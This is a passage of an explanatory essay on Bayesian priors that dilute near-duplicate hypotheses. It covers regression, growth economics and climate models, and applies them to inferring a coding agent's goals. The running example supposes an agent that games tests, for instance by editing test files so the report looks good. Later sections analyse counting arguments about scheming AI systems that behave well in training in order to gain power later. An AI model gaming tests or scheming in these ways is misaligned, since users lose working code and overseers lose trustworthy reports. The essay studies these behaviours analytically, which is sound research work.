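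This prior penalizes redundancy within a model, but not redundancy between similar models built from different variables. The model that contains only X2 and the model that contains only X3 are practically the same, but each has a single predictor, so its determinant is 1 and it keeps its full weight.

In George's example, as the near-copies become exact, the penalty removes every model with two or more of them. Twenty models remain, all with equal weight: the null model, X1 alone, nine models with one copy, and nine with X1 and one copy. The prior on the X1-only model rises from 1/1024 to 1/20. But models with a copy still outweigh models without one by nine to one, the same imbalance as in the list of nine variants and one rival.

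The documentation of *rmsBMA*, a software package for model averaging, also objects that George's approach is empirical, because it relies on the correlations among the predictors, and therefore departs from a fully Bayesian choice of prior. Steel answers the same objection to a different prior by arguing that a regression models the response given the predictors, so a prior can depend on the predictors as long as it doesn't use the response. That answer seems right, and it applies to George's priors too. As an alternative, the package lets the user set the penalty for groups of predictors that belong to the same theory.

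George's third proposal, which uses distances between models, is not limited to regression.

### A tree prior that dilutes as a side effect

Some priors dilute although nobody designed them to. George's example is a prior that Chipman, George and McCulloch proposed for decision trees, which make predictions by asking a series of questions about the predictors, such as whether a patient is under 40. Their prior doesn't list all the possible trees and weight them. It describes a random process that grows a tree:

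1. Split the data at random into successive branches.
2. For each split, pick one of the available predictors, all with the same probability.
3. Pick a split point for that predictor, again with equal probabilities, from the values that occur in the data.

Suppose the only predictors are age, which has 60 possible split points, and whether the patient smokes, which has one. An equal prior over the 61 trees with a single split would give age a total weight of 60/61. The growing process gives age 1/2 and each split on age 1/120. Adding near-duplicate splits, such as "under 41" alongside "under 40", doesn't change the total weight on age.

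This works for split points but not for predictors. If the data contained nine near-copies of age, the second step would choose one of them nine times out of ten.

### What clones do to the posterior

Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, follow the problem through to the posterior. George is one of the authors. Their list has p ordinary predictors and k exact copies, or clones, of one more predictor, x. Every predictor goes into the model with probability θ. For any given choice of ordinary predictors, they compare the prior weight of all the models that add at least one clone with the weight of the one model that adds none:

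weight with clones / weight without clones = 1 / (1 − θ)^k − 1

When θ is 1/2, which is the equal prior, the ratio is 2^k − 1. For ten clones it is 1,023.

The clones outweigh their absence only if (1 − θ)^k is below 1/2, although Barbieri and colleagues say that they do so for every value of θ. With ten clones and a θ of 0.05, (1 − θ)^k is 0.60 and the ratio is 0.67, so the model without clones has more weight. Small values of θ are common. Economists who study growth, for example, have often assumed that about 7 of 67 candidate predictors belong in the model, which makes θ about 0.10. The clones then outweigh their absence only if there are at least seven of them.

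Data normally count against a useless predictor. Barbieri and colleagues use a standard prior for the coefficients, the g-prior, under which adding a predictor that has no correlation at all with the response divides the marginal likelihood by √(1 + n). With 100 observations, that is a factor of 10. But the model pays this penalty only once, however many clones it contains, while the prior ratio roughly doubles with each clone. Under the equal prior, and with x unrelated to the other predictors, the posterior probability that a useless x belongs in the model is:

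- 0.09 if x appears once on the list
- 0.60 if it appears four times
- 0.99 if it appears ten times

With four or more clones, the analyst will therefore conclude that x probably matters, regardless of the response data. More data help only slowly, since seven clones are enough to produce the same result even with 10,000 observations.

Barbieri and colleagues extend the single penalty to near-copies, but it fails there for the same reason that the spinner works poorly on them. The difference between two near-copies is an extra predictor, and the model incurs a further penalty for using it. If the differences are also uncorrelated with the response, ten near-copies of a useless predictor reach a posterior of 0.61 instead of 0.99, so exact clones are the worst case.

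### The beta-binomial prior

Analysts seldom know what θ should be, so they often give it a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which produces the beta-binomial prior. If a and b are both 1, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and so is every model size. Models of the same size share that size's weight equally.

This prior contains no information about correlations, but it reduces the effect of clones considerably. If the model already includes i of the p ordinary predictors, and a and b are 1, the ratio of the weight with clones to the weight without them is

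[product of (p + 1 + j) / (p − i + j) for j = 1 to k] − 1

With ten clones and 20 ordinary predictors, two of them already in the model, most of the factors cancel and the ratio is (29 × 30 × 31) / (19 × 20 × 21) − 1, or about 2.38. Under the equal prior it is 1,023. With a hundred clones the ratio is about 216, compared with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ under the equal prior.

The improvement depends on the model being small. The ratio is 239 with ten of the 20 ordinary predictors included and about 2,280 with 13, which is more than twice the ratio under the equal prior. When a model already contains many predictors, θ is likely to be high, and a high θ makes adding clones more probable.

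The beta-binomial prior also doesn't fix the weight of the clones as a group, so it isn't a dilution prior by George's definition. The table shows each prior applied to George's ten predictors, with the near-copies treated as exact copies.

| | Equal prior | Beta-binomial prior (a = b = 1) | Collinearity prior | Dilution prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| X1 alone | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
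| Copies without X1 | 0.499 | 0.409 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| X1 and copies | 0.499 | 0.491 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The beta-binomial prior mostly adds weight to the null model. The model with only X1 gets nine times the weight it has under the equal prior, but only about 1/27 of its weight under the dilution prior.

### Correcting the inclusion probability of each clone

For exact clones there is a simple correction. Barbieri and colleagues keep θ for the ordinary predictors and give each clone a smaller inclusion probability:

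1 − (1 − θ)^(1/k)

The probability that at least one clone enters the model is then exactly θ, the same as for an ordinary predictor. With θ at 0.5 and ten clones, each clone's probability is 0.067. In George's example, which has nine clones, it is 0.074, which gives the four values of one quarter in the last column of the table. Predictors still enter independently, as in the coin-tossing prior, but the analyst has to recalculate the probabilities whenever a clone is added to the list.

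The corrected prior introduces weight splitting. The median probability model, a common choice when a single model is needed, includes every predictor whose posterior inclusion probability is at least 0.5. Suppose the data leave no doubt that x belongs in the model. With ten clones and the corrected prior, each clone's posterior inclusion probability is 0.067/0.5, or 0.13, because any of the others could take its place. The median probability model therefore leaves x out altogether. Barbieri and colleagues show that, for exact clones under the g-prior, the single model that predicts best includes x when the probability that at least one clone belongs is above 0.5. As with the coding agent, the analyst should combine the group before applying a threshold.

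They also describe when the equal prior would be correct. If an analyst believes that each of k highly correlated genes has its own even chance of being in the model, then a longer list of such genes should be more likely to include at least one that belongs. The correction is for an analyst who gives the even chance to the group as a whole. They say it is far harder to make general recommendations for correlation patterns less clear-cut than exact clones.

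### Effects on real data

Dilution priors can change an analyst's conclusions without improving predictions. Moser and Hofmarcher (2014), in *Model Priors Revisited*, compared several priors on economic growth data and found that their predictive power was similar. In an earlier version of the study, in Moser (2015), *Macroeconomic Applications of Bayesian Model Averaging*, the data had 24 ordinary predictors, an indicator for countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and 24 interaction terms, each the product of the indicator and one ordinary predictor. The interaction terms let a predictor such as mining have a different effect in these countries, but they overlap heavily with the variables from which they are built.

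The study compared the equal prior, a local version of the tessellation prior and several heredity priors. A strong heredity prior excludes any model that contains an interaction term but not both of its component variables.

| Inclusion probability | Equal prior | Strong heredity prior | Tessellation prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Mining | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
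| Africa × mining | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Income in 1960 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Africa indicator almost certainly matters under one of the three priors and probably doesn't under another. But the interaction between Africa and mining stays important under all three, so the priors disagree less than the indicator alone suggests. To test prediction, Moser and Hofmarcher held out between 1 and 70 observations at a time and repeated each test 1,000 times. With 70 held out, the average log predictive scores of all the priors lay between −3.409 and −3.426, a range less than half as large as the standard errors.

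These results are limited evidence about dilution, for two reasons. The local tessellation prior also changes how much weight large and small models get, so its effect on the inclusion probabilities may not come from dilution alone. And the heredity priors, which had the largest effects, depend on a rule about interaction terms rather than on how similar the models are, although Steel counts them as a form of dilution prior.

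Results from other data can be much less sensitive to the choice of priors. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), a meta-analysis, uses a dilution prior for its main results. It repeats the analysis with two other combinations of priors, both with a beta-binomial model prior, and finds nearly identical inclusion probabilities.

The largest comparison of model priors, Porwal and Raftery's (2022) *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, tested eight priors in simulations based on 14 real datasets. The beta-binomial prior with a and b equal to 1 did best on average, and the equal prior did less well. Porwal and Raftery excluded dilution priors and other priors that link the predictors, saying that these required heavy computation, had worked only with fairly few predictors, and were not available in public software. Packages such as *rmsBMA* now offer dilution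 priors, so the last reason no longer holds. It is still unknown whether a dilution prior would beat the beta-binomial prior on those datasets.

The small change in predictions is not surprising. Barbieri and colleagues note that forcing a useless predictor into a regression usually does limited harm, because it is only one of several. The regression also estimates the predictor's coefficient from the data, and the estimate tends to be small if the predictor is useless. Goal hypotheses have no coefficient that can shrink to make a wrong hypothesis harmless, and in the coding-agent example the choice of prior moved the prediction from 0.70 to 0.30. The growth results are therefore weak evidence that duplicates would do little harm to predictions about an agent.

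### Comparing two models at a time

George recommends dilution priors for averaging over all the models, where they keep a large group of bad but similar models from outweighing a good, isolated one. They can also help when there are too many models to list. Analysts then search with algorithms that move from model to model and spend most of their time where the probability is high, so without dilution a cluster of bad models can trap the search.

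George does not recommend dilution priors for comparing two models, because their relative strength shouldn't depend on whether a third model is on the list. In the ten-predictor example, the corrected inclusion probabilities give X1 alone a prior of 0.25 and X2 alone a prior of 0.020, so X1 alone starts out 12.5 times as probable just because X2 has eight near-copies. For this kind of question George prefers the Bayes factor, which doesn't involve the priors on the models.

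Chipman, George and McCulloch made this separation with their decision trees. They used the tree-growing prior to guide the search, then selected among the trees by marginal likelihood alone. An observer of the coding agent could similarly use diluted weights to predict what the agent will do next, and a Bayes factor to report whether the agent's record favors "do what the user asked" over one particular variant.

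### Applying the methods to goals

In regression, an analyst can measure how similar two models are from the design matrix, a table with one row for each observation and one column for each predictor. This doesn't require the response data that will later test the models. Goal hypotheses usually have no such table. "Every test in the folder passes" and "the test command finishes without an error" have no correlation until somebody chooses the situations in which to compare them.

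The collinearity prior is the hardest to transfer. It could help if an observer built goals by combining features, such as passing tests, short code and few changed files. Measuring those features over a fixed set of possible actions would produce something close to a design matrix, and the prior would penalize goals that reward the same thing twice. But each of the nine variants in the coding-agent example has only one component, so the prior would leave that list unchanged.

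The spinner needs only imaginary data and a measure of fit. George suggests that, for other kinds of regression, the analyst could change the distribution of the imaginary response and measure fit by the deviance, which comes from the likelihood. Goal hypotheses already provide likelihoods, so one could extend the idea to them:

1. Choose a set of situations and make up a random action for the agent in each.
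2. For each goal, find the noise level β at which the Boltzmann model gives the made-up actions the highest probability.
3. Record the goal with the highest probability, dividing the win equally if there is a tie.

Suppose the set consists of 11 tasks in which the tests contradict the instructions, and for each task a coin toss decides which of the two the imaginary agent satisfies. In half the rounds, most of the tosses favor the instructions, and "do what the user asked" wins. In the other half, the nine variants tie, provided that they agree on all 11 tasks. The rival's prior is therefore 1/2 and each variant's is 1/18. This is the same as the half-and-half prior, but the procedure reaches it without the nine variants being labeled as a family.

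The second step matters because, at a fixed β, a goal that makes the agent indifferent would fit random behavior best. It gives every choice a probability of 0.5, while a goal that gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a geometric mean of only 0.3 when the actions are random. Fitting β separately for each goal removes this advantage, since every goal gives the same probabilities as the indifferent one when β is 0. In George's version, comparing only models with the same number of predictors serves a similar purpose.

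The choice of situations matters even more, because the spinner can only use differences between hypotheses that show up in those situations. If the tests and the instructions agree in all 11 tasks, the ten hypotheses tie every time and the rival's prior falls back to 1/10.

The tree-growing prior may be the easiest to adapt, because it requires no measure of similarity. A language model could first propose a few distinct kinds of goal and then several precise versions of each, with the prior divided equally at each stage. Asking for more versions would then leave the prior weight of each kind unchanged. But if the language model proposed "pass the tests" and "get a green test report" as different kinds of goal in the first stage, each would get a full share of the prior, as two near-copies of age would in a decision tree.

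## Fixed shares for families, and when more variants deserve more weight

In the coding-agent example, one observer gave half the prior to "do what the user asked" and split the other half among nine versions of "pass the tests". That is a two-level prior. It divides the weight among families, then divides each family's share among its variants:

prior of a variant = share of its family × share of the variant within the family

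Neither division has to be equal. An observer who has watched many coding agents might give "every test in the folder passes" half of its family's share and spread the rest over the other eight variants. The family's likelihood is then the average of its variants' likelihoods, weighted by their shares.

Economists have used priors like this since the early 2000s to compare theories of economic growth, and their work is the closest precedent for weighting families of goals.

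### Growth theories as families

Economists who try to explain growth often have several variables that measure the same thing. Brock, Durlauf and West (2003), in *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments*, object that the equal prior treats two measures of one theory as measures of two different theories. They compare the problem to the red bus and the blue bus. A nested model of travel choices can avoid it by having the commuter first choose between car and bus, then between bus colors. A new color of bus then takes most of its riders from the other buses. Brock and colleagues nest their prior over growth models in the same way.

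Their question was whether countries in sub-Saharan Africa should cut tariffs to grow faster. The data cover growth in income per person from 1960 to 1985, and 31 of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. Every model includes the tariff variable and the variables of the standard Solow growth model, such as investment and population growth. The prior over everything else has three levels:

1. Each of six further theories enters the model with the same probability, whichever others are in it. The theories concern exchange rates, government spending, inflation, and the economic, financial and political systems.
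2. If a theory is in the model, every nonempty combination of its variables is equally likely. The political theory has two variables, an index of democracy and a measure of civil liberties, so it has three combinations.
3. Each resulting model comes in two versions. In one, sub-Saharan Africa follows the same growth process as the rest of the world. In the other, it has a process of its own.

Suppose the inclusion probability at the first level is 1/2. Each of the three political combinations then has a prior of 1/6. A third political variable would raise the number of combinations to seven and lower each one's prior to 1/14, but the theory's total prior would stay at 1/2. Under the equal prior, that total would rise from 3/4 to 7/8.

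Several growth theories can be true at once, so each theory gets the same probability of being in the model, rather than an equal share of one total. The coding-agent list assumed that exactly one hypothesis was true, but an agent could want to do what the user asked and also want the tests to pass for their own sake. To allow for this, an observer could use the same kind of prior as for the growth theories. With an inclusion probability of 1/2 for each family, four cases each get a prior of 1/4: the agent wants only to pass the tests, only to do what the user asked, both, or neither.

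### What the growth studies found

Averaging over the models gave a tariff coefficient of about −0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so higher tariffs went with lower growth. Ordinary regressions gave −0.54 with only the standard variables and −0.57 with all the variables. All three estimates support a tariff cut, so averaging didn't change the advice. Brock and colleagues say averaging was valuable because it showed that the advice didn't depend on one choice of variables.

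One of their results comes close to comparing their prior with the equal prior, though they did not set out to do this. Before the third level, there are 4,096 (2¹²) models, so the six theories have twelve variables between them. If each theory has two variables, as the political theory does, the equal prior is identical to the two-level prior with an inclusion probability of 0.75. The average coefficient was −0.595 with that probability and −0.599 with a probability of 0.5. This is a weak test because families of two allow little duplicate inflation and the tariff variable was in every model anyway.

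The advice was more sensitive to the third level. When the versions with a separate African growth process started with half the prior weight, the data reduced their weight to 0.014. But when Brock and colleagues imposed a separate process on every model, the tariff coefficient for African countries became −1.23 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Its magnitude was now less than twice its standard deviation, which made it too uncertain to justify a tariff cut under their rule.

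*Are Any Growth Theories Robust?* (Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan, 2008) examined which growth theories hold up when the analyst allows for model uncertainty. The theories included what economists call fundamental explanations of growth. The working-paper version names geography, institutions, ethnic divisions and religion, and notes that support for them usually came from very particular choices of model. According to Steel, the paper's prior was uniform over theories instead of individual models, with an adjustment for collinearity.

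The adjustment matters when two variables of the same theory overlap. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and the adjustment is the determinant from George's collinearity prior, which is 0.19 for this pair. The model with both variables then gets 9% of the theory's share, and each model with a single variable gets 46%. In the tariff study, each of the three models would get a third.

Durlauf and colleagues found little evidence that the fundamental theories explain growth. They found strong evidence for the effects of macroeconomic policy, and differences between regions that none of the theories explained. They concluded that cross-country regressions are of limited use for settling which growth theories matter most.

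It is hard to tell how much of this came from giving theories equal shares, because the study also averaged over models, whereas the earlier work relied on one. Steel describes two other model-averaging analyses, by Lenkoski and colleagues and by Eicher and Newiak, that reached a different conclusion, finding that geography, trade and institutions were all important for development. The growth literature therefore shows that a two-level prior is practical for thousands of models, but not that it leads to better answers.

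### Grouping predictors by correlation

Brock and colleagues sorted their variables into theories by hand. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (Ma, 2018) uses the correlations among the predictors instead. Its prior comes from a random procedure that builds a regression model one predictor at a time, either stopping or adding another at each step. Ma adapts it to near-duplicates in two stages.

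The first stage groups the predictors into clusters by the absolute value of their correlations. Ma suggests a high threshold, such as 0.9, and complete linkage, which requires every pair in a cluster to meet the threshold. Otherwise, a chain of similar pairs could put two quite different predictors in the same cluster. Each time the second stage adds a predictor, it gives every cluster with unused members the same probability and divides that probability equally among those members.

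For example, suppose ten predictors form four clusters:

- X1, X2 and X3
- X4 and X10
- X5, X7 and X9
- X6 and X8

If the model already contains X1, X4, X5, X6 and X8, the last cluster is used up and the other three get 1/3 each. X10 is the only one left in its cluster, so it gets the full 1/3. X2, X3, X7 and X9 get 1/6 each.

The procedure balances the clusters at each step, but it doesn't reduce a cluster's share after one of its members has entered the model. Once X1 is in, X2 and X3 together are as likely to come next as X10, even though X2 and X3 would add almost nothing new.

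George's example has one distinct predictor and nine near-copies of one another. If every model size is equally likely, which is one of Ma's options, the model with only the distinct predictor gets a prior of 0.045, and the models with near-copies but without the distinct predictor get 0.091 in total. The ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of the near-copies, compared with 45 to 1 under the beta-binomial prior and 1 to 1 under George's dilution prior. But 0.77 of the prior weight goes to models that contain both the distinct predictor and near-copies, since any model with more than two predictors has to include redundant ones. Ma offers the method as an illustration and doesn't claim it is the best way to handle redundancy.

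The threshold also creates a sharp boundary. Two predictors with a correlation of 0.91 share one cluster's probability, while two with a correlation of 0.89 each get a full share.

### Where one family ends and another begins

Sorting goals by hand has the same weakness. Suppose the observer of the coding agent decides that "pass the tests" covers two kinds of goal. One is to write code that really passes the tests, and the other is only to make the test report look good, which editing the test files would achieve just as well. There are now three families, including "do what the user asked", so each gets 1/3. The prior on passing the tests, in either sense, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the nine variants haven't changed.

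The observer could also split "do what the user asked" into following the letter of the request and following its evident purpose. The table shows the effect of these choices when the record is three times as likely under either form as under any of the test variants. The last column gives the probability that the agent satisfies the tests on the next task where they contradict the instructions, assuming that this probability is 0.9 under each test variant and 0.1 under the other hypotheses.

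| How the observer sorts the goals | Prior on the tests | Posterior on the tests | Predicted chance of satisfying the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test family, one user family | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Two test families, one user family | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| One test family, two user families | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Nine test families, one user family | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

In the last row every variant is its own family, which is the equal prior again. With one user family, the formula for duplicate inflation still applies, with the number of test families in place of the number of variants. Two test families lower the rival's log odds by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 2.2 nats for nine variants. The weights therefore still depend on the list under the two-level prior, but much less, because a language model can easily turn nine variants into ninety, while it is harder to argue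 that wanting the tests to pass is ninety different kinds of goal.

Adding a level can help. If the observer puts both test families under one heading and gives the heading 1/2, each test family gets 1/4 and the split no longer changes their combined weight. But the observer then has to choose the headings, and someone else could divide those too.

Brock and colleagues acknowledge that sorting theories is a judgment call, but they tried to define the theories so that whether one belonged in the model was roughly independent of whether the others did. Goals that exclude each other can't be independent, but the buses suggest a similar check. If the blue bus stops running, most of its passengers will take the red bus. The observer can likewise imagine ruling out one goal and consider where its weight should go. Suppose the agent refuses an easy chance to edit the test files, which rules out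 "make the report look good". If that mainly makes the observer more confident that the agent wants code that really passes, the two goals belong in one family. If the observer would instead raise the weight of every remaining goal in the same proportion, including "do what the user asked", the two goals belong in separate families.

When people still disagree about the boundaries, the observer can calculate the prediction for every reasonable way of sorting the goals into families. The first three rows of the table give predictions between 0.21 and 0.42. A supervisor who lets the agent work alone only if the chance that it puts the tests first is below 0.1 would supervise it in all three cases. With a cutoff of 0.35, the decision would depend on how the observer sorted the goals, and the supervisor should know that.

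### When each variant has its own chance of being true

So far, the number of variants has been an accident of how someone wrote the list, but it doesn't have to be. Barbieri and colleagues considered the equal prior right if each correlated gene had its own even chance of belonging in the model.

The same distinction applies to goals. Ten descriptions of one disposition should share a single weight, because they are all true or all false together. But a family should get more weight when training could produce its dispositions separately, since each is another way for the agent to end up in that family.

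Two simple accounts of how the coding agent acquired its goal lead to opposite conclusions:

- Training first settles whether the agent cares about the tests or about the user's request, with equal chances. If it settles on the tests, smaller details of the training determine which of the nine variants the agent has. The family's prior is then 1/2.
- Ten separate dispositions compete during training, nine of them concerned with tests, and each is equally likely to win. The family's prior is then 9/10.

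The first account of training gives the half-and-half prior and the second gives the equal prior, so each prior is correct if the account behind it is correct. An observer who finds the two accounts equally plausible can average the priors, which gives the family a probability of 0.70. If the record is again three times as likely under the rival, the family's probability falls to 0.44.

In an intermediate case, the nine wordings might describe only three dispositions that training could produce separately, such as caring about each test's result, about the exit code of the test command, and about the percentage on the report. If each of the three is as likely as the rival beforehand, the family gets a prior of 3/4 and a posterior of 1/2. The three dispositions may behave identically in every task so far and still deserve separate shares, so similar predictions alone aren't enough to decide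 whether variants should share a weight.

### Counting programs and network parameters

Two well-known ideas count the ways of producing a behavior, and both reward behaviors that can arise in many ways.

The older one is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, which assigns a probability to any sequence of symbols. That probability is the chance that a computer would output the sequence if its program were written by coin tosses. Each program of L bits has a probability of 2^(−L), and the probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that produce it. Suppose the computer reads a tape of 30 random bits. One function needs a program of 20 bits, and the computer ignores the other 10, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tapes compute it. Another function needs 25 bits, so only 32 tapes compute it. The first function is 32 times as probable, even though all 1,024 of its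 tapes do the same thing.

This is consistent with the rule that descriptions of the same thing should share a weight. Each tape is a separate outcome of the coin tosses, so the number of tapes that compute a function measures how often a random tape computes it. Writing one tape down twice doesn't make it any more likely to come up, and nine English wordings of a goal are more like nine copies of one tape than nine different tapes.

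Having a large number of programs also increases the sum less than one might expect. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that the total for any output is at most a fixed multiple of the contribution of its shortest program. The multiple depends on the programming language but not on the output. Long programs have such small probabilities that even a huge number of them can't make up for the lack of a short one beyond this multiple.

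The second idea applies to neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of the parameters give the same behavior. The share of parameter space that produces a behavior is its volume. For example, an agent might have just two parameters, which set how strongly it is drawn to passing tests and to following instructions, and put the tests first only if the first number is more than twice the second. If both numbers are random and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/4, which is the area of the region where the condition holds. If an observer divides that region into nine parts and names each one, their total area is still 1/4.

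Volume depends on how one measures it. If the squares of the two numbers are uniform instead, the probability is 1/8. For an actual network, the measure is the distribution from which the developers draw the starting parameters. Training then moves the parameters, so the starting volume may not predict the outcome. Mingard and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, using a range of networks and datasets. They found that how often training arrived at a particular function was closely correlated with how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same function. The networks were classifiers, whose behavior on a test set is easy to record, but there is no agreed way to tell which parameter settings of a large language model amount to a particular goal.

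### Counting arguments about goals

The best-known attempt to count goals concerns scheming. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the simplest form of the counting argument. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, such as wanting to do the tasks it is trained on. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training would serve nearly all of them. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without it, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

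Schemers are then a family with a vast number of variants. One wants to make paperclips and another wants to fill the galaxy with monuments, but they all behave the same way in training. More training data therefore can't reduce their number, and if every variant had the same prior, their combined weight would far exceed that of any rival.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version to this strict one. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a reason to think that training avoids it. As a possible mechanism, he notes that training changes a network in small steps, so if goals that lead to scheming are common, one may lie close to whatever half-formed goal the network already has.

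One objection is that the number of goals depends on how finely someone describes them. "Make paperclips" can become "make steel paperclips" and then "make steel paperclips before 2100". "Do what the user asked" can also be divided, according to how the agent treats unclear requests, multiple users or conflicting requests. If a list has 100 scheming goals and one honest goal, dividing the honest goal into 1,000 versions changes the odds from 100 to 1 in favor of scheming to 10 to 1 against it, with no new information about training.

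Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network learns to label 10-bit strings as 0 or 1, and trains on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible strings. There are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways to label the other 24, all of which fit the training data, but only one gets every label right. If each way were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance on those 24 strings. In practice, networks usually do far better than chance on new data when there is a pattern to learn.

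Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had made counting arguments of his own, replied that the count should be over programs or parameter settings, not functions. Simple functions take up more of that space, which would explain why networks generalize. His reply preserves counting as a method but removes most of the support for the simple argument about schemers. That argument would now have to compare the volume of parameters that produces scheming with the volume that produces honest good performance, and nobody can work that out by counting the long-term goals they can name.

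Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate component for its goal, one that could hold the goal of making paperclips as easily as any other. Without such a component, the different goals may not be separate ways for training to go wrong. This objection depends on how networks work internally, and it could be false for some future systems.

Carlsmith's looser argument is less vulnerable to these objections, because it doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. But it supports a different prior from the strict argument. It gives a reason to list schemers as a family with a substantial share, but not to increase that share whenever someone thinks of another goal a schemer might have. Carlsmith's suggestion about half-formed goals would justify making the share depend somewhat on the number of goals, since it describes how a larger number could affect the result of training.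 The size of that effect would depend on how training moves from one goal to another.

### Where the variants came from

In practice, an observer with a long list of variants can start by finding out what process produced them, and whether it would have produced them if the family were false. This treats the list itself as evidence:

odds of the family = odds before seeing the list × P(list if the family is true) / P(list if the family is false)

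Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the test family and its rival. Giving the ten hypotheses equal priors changes the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the family. This change is justified only if the process is nine times as likely to produce such a list when the agent wants the tests to pass as when it has the rival goal.

Most lists fall far short of that. If a language model writes ten hypotheses about coding agents before it has seen anything this agent did, it will write the same list whatever the agent's goal is, so the ratio is 1 and the nine variants should share the family's weight. The language model may list so many test-related goals because people often write about coding agents that exploit tests. That could be a reason to think such agents are common, but the observer can allow for it directly by giving the family a larger share, and the exact number of wordings provides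 no further evidence.

The same applies to variants that come from a grid. An analyst might represent one goal by nine versions that differ only in how heavily they discount later rewards. A finer grid would have given ninety, but the choice of grid has nothing to do with the agent.

If the language model reads the agent's record first, it may propose many test-related goals because the agent kept acting as if it cared about tests. The list then depends on the agent's actual goal. But the observer will use the same record to calculate the likelihoods, so giving the family extra weight for its many variants would count that evidence twice.

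A family's share should depend on counts when they come from separate training runs. Suppose the developers train the agent ten more times, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the data. In nine of the ten runs, the agent puts the tests ahead of the instructions when they conflict. That result would be unlikely if training usually produced agents that do what the user asked. If every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83, that another run of the same training will produce a test-passing agent. The observer can use that probability as the family's share. It depends on how many runs produced test-passing agents, so it would be the same if all nine agents had exactly the same variant of the goal.

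## Discounting a hypothesis for its similarity to others

A two-level prior requires someone to sort the goals into families first, and a different sorting gives different weights. An observer can avoid drawing these boundaries by measuring the distance between each pair of hypotheses and calculating the weights from those distances. A hypothesis then loses weight gradually as others get closer to it, instead of all at once when a pair crosses a threshold such as Ma's correlation of 0.9.

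The distance between two goal hypotheses could be the typical difference between their predictions over a fixed set of tasks. It is 0 if they always predict the same behavior.

### Weight in proportion to total distance

The simplest rule of this kind is the third dilution prior that George proposes, an idea he credits to J. M. Steele (not the Steel of the economics survey). It makes a model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances to all the other models. Three models that are equally far apart get 1/3 each. If the third model then becomes identical to the second, the first model's total is twice that of either copy, so the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

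One distance George mentions is the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible dataset. If there are too many models to compare every pair, the analyst can estimate a model's total from a random sample of the others.

This example has only one model besides the two copies, and the rule fails when there are more. Suppose the list has nine exact clones and two distinct rivals, with a distance of 1 between any two hypotheses that are not clones of each other. Each clone's total distance is 2 and each rival's is 10. The clones together get 9/19, or 0.47, and each rival gets 5/19, or 0.26, but the clones should count as one hypothesis, so that they and each rival get a third.

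In general, if clones make up a fraction p of such a list, their combined weight is proportional to p × (1 − p). Their share never exceeds one half, which is better than the 9/11 they would get from equal priors, but it approaches one half as the number of clones grows, however many rivals there are.

The rule also gives outlandish hypotheses extra prior weight. Suppose the list contains the nine test variants as exact clones, "do what the user asked" at a distance of 1 from them, and "give every file a prime number of lines" at a distance of 10 from everything else. The prime-number hypothesis gets a prior of 0.46, the nine clones share 0.45, and "do what the user asked" gets 0.09. A distance with an upper limit, such as the Hellinger distance, reduces this extra weight but doesn't remove it.

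### Dividing by the number of near-copies

A better rule first converts each distance into a similarity, which is 1 for identical hypotheses and close to 0 for very different ones. Each hypothesis then gets a weight proportional to

1 / (1 + sum of its similarities to the other hypotheses)

The denominator effectively counts the copies of a hypothesis, including the hypothesis itself. With nine clones and two rivals, each clone gets 1/9 and each rival gets 1. After rescaling, the nine clones together get a third of the weight, and each rival gets a third. The prime-number hypothesis gets no bonus for being unlike the others, because similarity can't fall below 0.

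Under this rule, a group of near-copies still counts as slightly more than one hypothesis, so some duplicate inflation remains. If nine variants all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, their weights add up to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 1.22, before rescaling. Adding more variants of the same kind cannot raise the sum above 1.25, which is 1 divided by the similarity. For variants with a similarity of 0.5, the limit is 2.

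### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have used this discount for years. Research institutes run their models under the same scenarios and put the results in a shared archive. The usual summary weights every model equally, which critics call "model democracy", but the models are not independent, since institutes borrow code from each other. *ClimateSet* (2023), a dataset for machine learning, gives the example of ACCESS-CM2, which uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 models. It also notes that the archive has up to 97 runs of some models and only one of others, so training on all the runs without weights would skew the results toward the models with the most runs.

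Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, combine the discount with a measure of how well each model matches observations:

weight of model i = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / [1 + sum over the other models j of exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)]

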